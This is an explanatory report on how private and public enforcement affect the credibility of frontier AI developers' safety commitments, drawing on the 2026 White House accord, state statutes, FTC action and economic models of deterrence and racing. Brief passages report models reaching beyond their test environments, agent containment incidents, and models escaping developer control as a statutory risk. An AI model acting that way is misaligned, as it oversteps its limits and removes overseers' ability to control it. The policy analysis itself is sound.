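# Private enforcement and the credibility of binding frontier AI commitments

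## What is a binding AI commitment, and who can enforce one?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They have promised governments and the public that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, disclose what the tests find and, in some cases, pause if a model proves too dangerous. Most of these promises began as voluntary, but a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026 made breaking some of them subject to a legal penalty. How far anyone can rely on the promises depends in large part on who can act when a developer breaks one. Governments sometimes can, and citizens, advocacy groups, investors, customers, rivals and auditors may be able to as well, though it is unclear how much their involvement adds.

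A commitment is a developer's statement that it will or will not do something. A company might say that outside experts will test how useful each new model would be to makers of biological weapons before the company releases it. The commitment is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence, whether through a statute, a contract, the company's charter or a court order. If the company wrote the same promise into its sales contract with a hospital chain, the hospitals could sue over a skipped test. The commitment is credible if other people expect the company to keep it because the company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. If a developer would lose its largest customers as soon as news of a skipped test came out, its promise is credible even if no contract mentions testing.

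Binding promises are not always credible. A statute with a $1 million fine binds a company that expects to earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but the fine alone gives little reason to think the company will wait.

Enforcement is public when a government body acts against a breach, for example when a state attorney general sues a developer for a penalty. It is private when anyone else detects a breach, proves it, or gets a court to penalise or stop it. Under this definition, an auditor who finds that a developer skipped a test and publishes the finding is a private enforcer, even if she never goes to court.

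### From a pledge to a court order

An AI developer can promise in several ways to have outside experts test every new model. Its chief executive may simply say so in an interview. If the company then skips the test, journalists can write about it, but there are usually no further consequences unless the statement misled customers or investors. Several companies may instead sign an accord, perhaps with a government. This makes the promise more public and gives each signatory a text to cite against the others, but signing a voluntary accord gives nobody a right to sue. A safety framework is normally more specific. It sets out which risks a developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A developer that publishes a framework voluntarily can also rewrite it.

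A statute can make a developer's framework legally binding by requiring the developer to follow it, so that breaching the framework breaks the law. Under a contract, the developer makes the promise to a particular party, such as a large customer, and that party can sue if the developer breaks it, but outsiders generally cannot. The strictest form is a court order, in which a judge directs the company to act, for example by running a test. A company that disobeys risks being held in contempt of court and fined. But court orders come from lawsuits and settlements, so someone must first have the right to sue.

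### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent AI promise of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has almost no legal force. President Donald Trump, who has adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, signed it on 29 September with executives of six companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

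Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
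3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with the problems.

The clause on hacking followed a run of disclosures: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, as the National Law Review pointed out: the text contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no standards for who counts as an independent auditor. The companies do not have to publish the auditors' findings either, a gap that PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* also stressed. A developer could therefore announce that it had passed an independent audit, and the public could not check the claim.

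The accord's wording is also weak. The longest extracts in print, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), open with "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the accord, counted 308 words, with "should" throughout and no deadlines. It also argued that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight of some kind, so signing required nothing new of them. Zuckerberg considered the commitment to several layers of audit a significant step that ought to give people more confidence. Judging by the text, AI Central's argument is stronger. A promise gives an observer little new reason to expect good behaviour if it only describes what the companies say they already do and nobody outside can check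 it.

The law might still reach a broken promise of this kind through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has long treated a company's failure to keep its promises to customers as a form of deception. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Suppose a developer publicly commits to independent audits, businesses choose its product partly for that reason, and the developer never hires an auditor. Although the promise was voluntary, the developer may not use it to mislead buyers. The accord supports this argument because its opening sentence refers to developing the technology in a way that "builds trust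 with customers and the public".

"We believe" and "should" make the case harder, because it is difficult to prove that a company did not hold a belief, and a sentence about what companies should do is not obviously a claim about what this company does. Without a deadline, there is also no clear day on which a signatory is in breach. The strongest basis for a claim is probably the accord's closing line, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", because it reads as a statement about the signatories' actual intentions. Even then, a first deception case typically ends in an order about future conduct, and the heavy penalties come only if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2011 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

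Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, so all of this depends on the Commission's willingness to act, and it has shown some. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). AI Central reported that the investigation became public on 30 September, had been running for weeks, and concerned the companies' disclosure and containment practices after a series of incidents with AI agents. It therefore began before the accord and does not test it. Ferguson and Trump have stressed that they will enforce existing law strictly against bad conduct. But Trump has also said that AI firms should police themselves, and a later chairman could drop the investigation.

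### What the state statutes add

California, New York and Illinois have made the safety framework itself enforceable, through statutes that share most of their wording. The statutes cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They address "catastrophic" risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion. The incident must be one in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

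The enforcement clauses are in California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The California text is from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. A briefing the following week from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), confirms SB 315's terms and gives the start dates for all three acts.

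| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | The same framework and honesty duties; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
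| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general; the act creates no private right of action | Attorney general only; the act creates no private right of action |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; a state office may also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same amounts as New York |
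| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

In each state, one elected official decides whether to seek a penalty for a broken framework. The New York and Illinois legislatures expressly declined to create a private right of action, meaning a legal right of private persons to sue over the breach of a statute. California's SB 53 allows the civil penalty to be recovered in an action "brought only by the Attorney General", but it has no general sentence ruling out private suits, and it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A private party could therefore argue that another California law lets it sue over the same conduct.

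The penalties are small for companies of this size. At the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, before an amendment cut both figures by 90 percent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the statutes explains how to count violations, so an attorney general could argue that ten skipped tests are ten breaches. But the penalty clauses provide only for money and do not expressly empower anyone to ask a court to halt a release.

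The statutes have two further limits. First, all frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no matching fine. Second, a large developer writes its own framework and can change a promise it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The statutes penalize a company for departing from its current framework or lying about it, but do much less to stop it from adopting a weaker one.

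Outsiders will also struggle to detect breaches, because the company and the state hold most of the evidence that would prove them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models go to state officials, and all three acts exempt them from public-records requests.

Employees are the exception, since they can see inside the company. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it may not use contracts to prevent such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows on the balance of the evidence that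 her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can ask for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), which stays in force during an appeal, and the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

Lawyers have read these remedies differently. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* described them as a private right of action with fee-shifting, a rule that makes the loser pay the winner's costs. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) described the relief as limited to injunctions and fees. The statute's text weighs against that narrower reading, because it makes the remedies available in addition to those under all other state laws, including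 California's general whistleblower statute. On either reading, the employee sues over what the company did to her. She cannot use the suit to collect a penalty for the underlying breach of the framework, though her report may prompt the attorney general to seek one.

Illinois protects the same group of employees and extends its general Whistleblower Act to cover disclosures of SB 315 violations. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

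Federal law could also preempt, or displace, all three statutes. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are nearly the same areas the three states regulate. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that would let more protective state laws survive.

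### Who else can act

Some private enforcers have no personal stake in the breach, such as an advocacy group that sues a developer in the public interest. A nonprofit tried this in November 2026. Such plaintiffs tend to have trouble establishing standing, which requires a sufficient stake in the dispute, often a concrete injury. Legislatures can ease this problem by authorizing citizen suits, in which members of the public sue those who violate a statute, but none of the three frontier AI statutes authorizes them.

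Investors who bought shares relying on a false assurance do have a stake, as do customers whose contracts promised testing, founders who gave money on stated conditions, and rivals who lost business to a company that skimped on safety. So does the Californian whistleblower. These plaintiffs' claims depend on their own losses or contracts, which may not match the danger that the safety promise was about.

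Third-party monitors are auditors, evaluators and watchdogs outside the developer. They check whether it keeps its commitments, but finding a breach does not by itself give them the right to sue. From 2028, SB 315 will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. A monitor's findings matter when someone with more power uses them, and the FTC's investigation may become an example. AI Central reported that the FTC planned to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that had examined several of the agent incidents.

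## What does a private enforcer add to credibility?

The economist George Stigler used his own job to illustrate that every promise needs enforcement. He and his employer enforced his contract to teach certain classes by negotiation and, if that failed, by legal action, though only against large departures from it. A frontier developer's promise to test its models is harder to enforce. Most of the people it protects have no contract with the developer and cannot see whether the test took place, and under the state statutes only an attorney general can seek the penalty. Letting more people enforce the promise makes it more credible only if this changes what the developer expects to gain and lose by breaking it.

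### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a promise and loses *S* if someone proves the breach. *S* covers everything the breach then costs the company, including fines, damages, legal fees and lost customers. If the chance of this happening is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *S*, and a developer that cares only about money keeps its promise when

*g* ≤ *p* × *S*.

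Economists of law enforcement have long used this rule. In Polinsky's *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979), for example, a driver double-parks outside a hospital if the gain exceeds the expected fine. The rule assumes that the developer is risk neutral, meaning it treats a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. A company that dreads large losses is easier to deter than the rule predicts, while one whose executives expect to leave before any judgment is harder to deter.

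The probability *p* is the product of the chances that someone detects the breach, that someone who knows about it pursues it, and that the pursuer proves it. If these chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, *p* is 0.12. A new right to sue that made pursuit certain would raise *p* only to 0.3, because half of all breaches would still go undetected and 40 percent of the cases would still fail.

Private parties can help with detection because some of them are closer to the evidence than any official. An engineer may know that an evaluation was never run. Outside researchers can test a released model and find that it does what its developer said the safeguards would prevent, but they learn little about what the company did before release unless an insider talks.

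Private enforcers probably make the most difference to whether violations are pursued. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, observed that public agencies tend to have small budgets relative to the money that more enforcement would bring in. The Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly failed to persuade the legislators who set its budget that another dollar spent on enforcement would yield far more than a dollar in tax. A private enforcer in that position could borrow the money and go ahead. It also wouldn't need approval from an official who has other priorities or whose government wants good relations with the industry.

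Private enforcers help least with proof. Much of a typical safety framework consists of what the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024 as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. Whether a model has the capability is often a matter of judgment. It may look harmless in one test but dangerous in another where testers phrase their requests differently or give it more tools. A plaintiff who can show that a developer skipped a test has a fairly simple case, but one who claims that the developer tested badly must win an argument between experts. The plaintiff can usually demand internal documents once a suit is under way, but she needs enough evidence to get that far.

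### An early release worth $100 million

Suppose the developer in the earlier example can release its model a month early, and earn the extra $100 million, only by skipping safety tests it promised to run. A $1 million fine would not stop it even if it were certain to pay (*p* = 1), so adding enforcers cannot help.

Now suppose that the sanction is one and a half times the gain, or $150 million. The developer keeps its promise once *p* reaches two thirds, because two thirds of $150 million is $100 million. An attorney general who succeeds three times in ten falls well short. If two private enforcers can also act, independently and with the same chance of success, the probability that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The expected loss is then $98.6 million, just below the $100 million gain. Adding a fourth such enforcer would raise the expected loss above the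 gain.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because all of them may need the same internal document. Suppose it comes to light with probability 0.4, and each enforcer who has it succeeds with probability 0.75. Each enforcer's overall chance is still 0.3, but additional enforcers add much less:

| Enforcers | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | Expected loss | Chance if all need the same document | Expected loss |
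|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | $45 million | 0.30 | $45 million |
| 2 | 0.51 | $77 million | 0.38 | $56 million |
| 3 | 0.66 | $99 million | 0.39 | $59 million |
| 4 | 0.76 | $114 million | 0.40 | $60 million |

The table assumes that the developer pays once, however many enforcers succeed. With a shared document, *p* can never exceed 0.4, no matter how many people have the right to sue. If a protected whistleblower raised the chance of the document coming out from 0.4 to 0.7, three enforcers would be enough, with *p* at 0.69 and an expected loss of $103 million. So where developers hold most of the evidence, as they do under the state statutes, a legislature that wants more deterrence should probably improve access to evidence before adding plaintiffs.

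Private suits can also increase *S*, although damages are usually based on the plaintiff's loss, not the developer's gain. If a developer skips a test and nobody is hurt, it owes little or nothing in damages.

An injunction instead takes away the gain itself. If the $100 million comes in evenly over the 30 days of the head start and a court halts the release after six, the developer keeps only $20 million. With an even chance of such an order, the expected gain from the early release falls from $100 million to $60 million, and a $150 million sanction will deter the developer at a *p* of 0.4 instead of 0.67. But the court would have to act within days, and the plaintiff may not have the necessary evidence by then. An order would also do little good if the developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone could have copied them.

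### Why a developer might want to be easy to sue

The developer may also benefit from the threat that private enforcers pose. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can benefit from giving others the power to hurt it. A company that nobody could sue, for example, would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody would have reason to trust it. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe the victim's promise of silence, but once free the victim has no reason to keep it. The victim can give himself a reason by confessing to something shameful that the kidnapper could reveal.

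If-then commitments have the same weakness as the victim's promise. The developer makes them when the dangerous capability is years away and gives up almost nothing by promising. It has to keep them when it has a powerful model and a rival is about to release another, which is when *g* is largest. A chief executive may sincerely intend to pause and still know that the board will press her not to. If she gives outsiders the power to impose a large loss on the company for failing to pause, she can point to that loss when the board presses her.

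Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied this reasoning to business, where companies support an exchange by giving each other something like hostages. He distinguished these reciprocal acts, which protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. A developer could give a hostage by depositing $150 million with a bank and agreeing to forfeit the money if an independent panel finds that it skipped a test. This would solve the problem of collecting a penalty. Observers might also learn something about the developer, because a company that expects to break its promise will be less willing to make the deposit.

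It is difficult to decide who should receive the $150 million. A hostage is safest with someone who has no use for it, since anyone who would profit from keeping it may look for a pretext to do so. If the forfeited money goes to the watchdog that reports the breach, the watchdog has a motive to report breaches that did not happen. If the money goes to the public treasury, the watchdog no longer has that motive, but it also loses the reward for investigating.

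Private enforcement can also be a form of delegation, in which the promiser hands a decision to someone who will not share its later temptation to break the promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists delegation as a commitment device alongside reputation, contracts and hardware. It also gives an everyday example of what people lose when they cannot commit. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane. He would let the cars behind him pass if he were sure none would take the space, but their drivers have no way to assure him, so everyone waits.

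Binding commitments can also do harm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the inability to make credible commitments can prevent mutual gains, but they also list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks. For example, a developer might promise to run a particular test that later turns out to be useless. A sensible regulator would let the developer substitute a better test, but a private plaintiff with a financial stake in the breach might not.

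### The dispute over paying enforcers

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that individuals and firms should investigate offences, prosecute them and keep the whole fine if they won. An enforcer who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. Their main worry was corruption. A public official gains little from convicting an offender who stands to lose a great deal, so a bribe can leave both better off. If the enforcer keeps the fine, the offender has to offer at least that much to bribe her.

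A developer is unlikely to bribe an attorney general, but an official who hopes for a job in the industry, or whose party depends on its support, may still be lenient. Private enforcers without these incentives would help in that case. But the proposal works best when many enforcers compete and any of them could find the evidence. Landes and Posner noted that the first enforcer to reach an offender is sometimes the only one with the incriminating information, in which case no one else is likely to follow. An employee with the only copy of a damning test result is in this position. If the law pays her less than the developer would lose, she and the developer could both profit from a private settlement that hides the result from the public.

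Landes and Posner's main objection was that profit-seeking enforcers would enforce too much. Investigation is expensive, so a government can save money by investigating rarely and setting a fine high enough to keep the expected penalty the same. But a high fine gives a private enforcer who keeps it a reason to investigate more, which uses up the resources the government was trying to save. This result assumes that private and public enforcers have the same costs, and it compares private enforcement with an ideal public enforcer. Landes and Posner stressed that it does not show that real governments do better.

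Over-enforcement of this sort is unlikely for frontier AI under present law. Even if a bounty hunter could keep 30 percent of a $1 million penalty, $300,000 would hardly pay for a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies. Over-enforcement would become a serious concern if a legislature raised the penalty to something like $150 million and paid a share to whoever sued.

Landes and Posner made a related argument that applies at any level of fine. Legal rules almost always forbid some conduct that lawmakers did not mean to forbid, and a public enforcer can correct for this by leaving such cases alone, as police officers do with minor traffic offences. A private enforcer will bring any profitable case. Safety frameworks contain both important and trivial promises, and a plaintiff could make money by suing over a report that a developer published two days late. But the discretion to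 ignore such cases also makes public enforcement unreliable, because an official who can ignore a late report can also ignore a skipped test. Limiting private suits to serious, easily verified breaches would reduce this conflict between discretion and reliability but not remove it.

More enforcement also means more mistakes. If a developer that keeps its promises still has a probability *q* of paying the sanction, keeping them lowers its risk by only *p* − *q*, and the condition becomes *g* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *S*. In the earlier example, four independent enforcers gave a *p* of 0.76 and an expected loss of $114 million. If together they also had a 10 percent chance of winning against an innocent developer, keeping the promise would save it only $99 million, less than it would gain by releasing early.

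### Why private enforcers may do too little

Polinsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Landes and Posner by asking how private enforcers earn a living. In his model people differ in how much they gain from a violation. *H*(*pf*) is the share whose gain is below the expected fine, *pf*, and who therefore obey the law. Private enforcers stay in business only if the fines they collect cover their costs, *c*(*p*):

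*pf* × [1 − *H*(*pf*)] ≥ *c*(*p*).

The term in square brackets is the share of people who still break the law. As enforcement improves, that share shrinks, and so does the enforcers' income from fines. If a violation does enormous damage, society wants to deter almost everyone, which would leave almost nobody to fine. Only a government can cover the shortfall from taxes. Polinsky concluded that private firms enforce too little whenever the damage is large enough and nearly everyone can be deterred, even if they are much cheaper than the government.

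He illustrated this with a case in which gains are spread evenly between zero and a person's entire wealth, and catching every violator would cost a quarter of society's income. If the fine takes everything a violator has, competing private enforcers push the probability of capture up to 0.75. A single private enforcer stops at 0.375, because catching more would deter too many of the violators whose fines provide its revenue. Neither probability rises with the harm violations cause. Paying competing enforcers a bounty larger than the fine can fix the problem, but no bounty would lead a single enforcer to go above 0.5. In a later model, from *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, intensive monitoring may even be unattainable, because enforcers foresee that strong deterrence will cut their revenue.

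This argument fits frontier AI better than Landes and Posner's does, because there are only a few large developers and a single breach could do immense harm. Suppose a specialist firm spends $10 million a year monitoring all of them and would receive 30 percent of a $150 million sanction, or $45 million. To break even, it needs to win a case about every four and a half years. If its work persuades every developer to comply, it goes bankrupt, and the developers can then start breaking their commitments again. Paying enforcers to monitor, through fees or grants, avoids this problem, although someone has to check that they do the monitoring. Polinsky's model also does not apply to advocacy groups funded by donations, since they do not have to cover their costs from penalties.

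Polinsky also assumed that the largest possible fine is everything the violator owns. For rich developers, a fine would hit the statutory caps long before it reached this limit, but the limit matters in a catastrophe. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to avoid the risk even if victims are certain to sue and win. No payment can make up for some harms, such as mass deaths, and after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning court to order payment. Developers therefore have to be penalized for breaking the promise itself, such as by skipping a test, before any harm occurs. Even then, no fine would deter a developer that believes being first to build some system is worth more than everything it owns. Only an order that actually stopped the work would help.

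Private enforcers also struggle when violations are hidden, a weakness that Landes and Posner's account of ordinary law helps explain. Victims of broken contracts and most car accidents know who is responsible and don't need the police to find out, which is one reason the law leaves such cases to private suits. Burglary victims seldom know who did it. A secretly skipped test is closer to burglary, and is harder to enforce against in one respect, because there may be no victim until something goes wrong.

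### Private motives and public benefits

Shavell (1997) explained that people deciding whether to sue ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which leads to too many suits, and the benefit of deterring future violations, which leads to too few. Suppose a customer lost $1 million because a developer skipped a promised security test. Suing would cost her $2 million, so she does not sue, even though the case would have persuaded other developers to run tests that prevent $50 million of harm. Another customer spends $2 million suing over a harmless error in a published document because she expects to win $3 million. The developer spends $5 million on its defence, so the suit uses up $7 million in total without making anyone safer.

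The argument assumes that plaintiffs care only about their own gains and costs, which is probably true of customers, rivals and investors. Their losses bear little relation to the danger of a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the developer and do not know they are at risk. The gap is smaller for an advocacy group, which may sue specifically to deter, though it may choose cases that please its donors over cases that reduce the most risk. Fee-shifting helps the customer with the $1 million loss, because she no longer has to pay the $2 million herself, but it does not discourage the customer with the harmless error from suing.

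### What a later government can undo

An attorney general can stop enforcing a commitment without a vote of the legislature, and the public may never learn of the decision. Landes and Posner pointed out that when officials have a monopoly on enforcing a law, they can nullify it by declining to prosecute. If citizens, customers and investors can sue as well, enforcement can continue even when an official does nothing or a developer wins over one office.

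A private enforcer makes the most difference when a developer can choose when to breach. Suppose the current attorney general would succeed against a breach with probability 0.6, and a successor friendlier to the industry would succeed with probability 0.05. A developer that waits for the successor faces an expected loss of $7.5 million from a $150 million sanction. Adding a private enforcer with an independent 0.3 chance of success raises the probability under the successor to about 0.34 and the expected loss to about $50 million. That is still only half of the $100 million gain from the breach, but the developer benefits much less from waiting.

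A legislature can take the private right away, but it has to do so openly, by passing a statute. The plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups who use the right will probably fight the statute, and the legislature may run out of time or votes. Still, voters and legislators have restricted private suits before. In 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64, which stopped people who had suffered no injury from suing under the state's unfair competition law, and two years later the state's supreme court applied the change to pending cases. Congress went further in 2005, when it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products and told courts to dismiss pending ones. Federal preemption could also take away a private right that a state created for AI.

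A legislature can also keep the right to sue but make it useless, for example by capping damages or ending fee-shifting. Judgments that plaintiffs have already won are safer. Congress cannot reopen a final judgment for damages, although a developer under a continuing injunction can ask the court to lift it once the underlying law has changed. Contracts also have some protection, because the US Constitution restricts the states' power to impair them, with exceptions for reasonable public purposes. A state would therefore find it harder to cancel a testing promise in a hospital chain's contract than to repeal a citizen's right to sue, but the chain might settle its claim in exchange for a discount.

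## Do developers hold back because they doubt rivals will be held to their word?

A developer may want every company to slow down but refuse to promise to do so itself, because it expects rivals to break the same promise and overtake it. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers a joint limit to a race but will accept the limit only if it is confident the other side will keep to it. If enforcement gave developers that confidence, they might make promises they now avoid.

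The worry predates the disputes of 2026. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

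### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers can each hold a dangerous model back until it is secure or race to release it. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The units are arbitrary, and the payoffs can include the value a company places on avoiding a disaster as well as its profit.

One developer is deciding whether to sign a binding promise to hold back. Its rival has signed, and the developer thinks that the law will hold the rival to its promise with probability *e*. A rival that escapes will race. Signing is therefore worth 3 with probability *e* and 0 otherwise, or 3*e* on average. If the developer refuses to sign, the deal collapses, both race and it gets 1. Signing pays when

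3*e* ≥ 1,

so *e* must be at least one third.

The decision to sign depends heavily on how much a developer would lose by holding back alone. It might lose customers, its best researchers and its influence over how other companies build AI. If these losses make lone restraint worth −3 instead of 0, signing is worthwhile only when 3*e* − 3(1 − *e*) ≥ 1, so *e* must be at least two thirds. At *e* = 0.5, the developer would sign if lone restraint were worth 0 but refuse if it were worth −3, although it wants the joint limit just as much in both cases.

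The example assumes that the developer is certain to be bound. If it instead has only an even chance of having to keep its promise, and would get 4 by racing while its rival holds back, then signing pays once *e* reaches one sixth, with lone restraint worth 0 again. A developer that expects to escape is more willing to sign, but its signature is weaker evidence of what it will do. Six companies may have been able to sign the White House accord on the same day partly because none of them ran much risk of being bound while the others escaped.

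*e* also differs from the chance that a court penalizes the rival. A rival that is certain to pay a fine smaller than its gain will still race, so *e* is close to zero. If the expected sanction exceeds the gain, the rival holds back and *e* is close to one, even if a court would miss some breaches. Private enforcers reassure other developers only if they raise the expected sanction above the rival's gain or can get an injunction in time.

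With several rivals, a single one that escapes may be enough to make holding back pointless. If each of *n* rivals is bound with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are bound is *eⁿ*. The required *e* rises quickly:

| Number of rivals | Required *e* if lone restraint is worth 0 | Required *e* if lone restraint is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
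| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

These figures are too high if a judgment against one rival would frighten the rest into complying.

Reassurance that rivals will keep their word helps in some AI races but not in others. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions, both players would rather pause but fear being exploited, so reassurance helps. Under others, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Reassuring the laggard would not help in that case, so someone has to stop it.

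### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers are free to refuse a safety commitment. In the simulation, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy successful strategies. A race lasts 100 rounds on average, and the prize for winning is 10,000, compared with a market benefit of 4 per round. Developing safely reduces a developer's payoff by 1 each round. An unsafe developer avoids that reduction and moves 1.5 times as fast, but with some probability a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

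Two unsafe developers share the prize as two safe ones do, but 1.5 times sooner. If we ignore the small payments along the way, the pair does better by being safe when the probability of disaster is above one third, because 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is then less than 1. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the probability of disaster is below about 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers race even though they would do better if they were all safe.

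Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before a race. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Developers can follow five strategies:

- Commit, and be safe if the other side commits too, but never punish a cheat.
- Do the same, but punish a partner that cheats.
- Refuse to commit, but be safe anyway.
- Commit and then cheat.
- Refuse to commit and race openly.

In the model, punishment slows down the developer that cheats. Under peer punishment, the cheated partner also slows itself down by imposing the penalty. An outside body such as the European Union can instead impose it without slowing the partner, which is called institutional punishment, so the model no longer has to include a separate strategy for punishers.

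In the dilemma range, voluntary commitments generally produced more safety than punishing all unsafe developers, including those that had promised nothing. Developers that punish cheats did well at the lower end of this range, partly because they race against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage over them. Commitments worked best when punishment hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. When it slowed both equally, some cheats survived. Institutional punishment gave similar results, and halving the penalty weakened them.

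In Han and colleagues' model, a partner or institution that punishes always catches the cheat, which removes much of the doubt that creates the assurance problem. Racing is also the better outcome in the model when the probability of disaster is below one third, because a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If disasters also harmed the public, safety would be the better outcome at much lower probabilities, and leaving open racers alone would be more dangerous. Peer punishment resembles a lawsuit by a rival, and institutional punishment resembles action by a regulator. Han and colleagues modelled the two separately, so their results do not show how much one would add to the other.

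### Experiments on joining a sanctioning institution

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how people respond when they can choose whether others may punish them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) put 84 participants into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, participants chose one of two communities and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In one community, members could then spend a token to remove three of another member's tokens or to give another member one.

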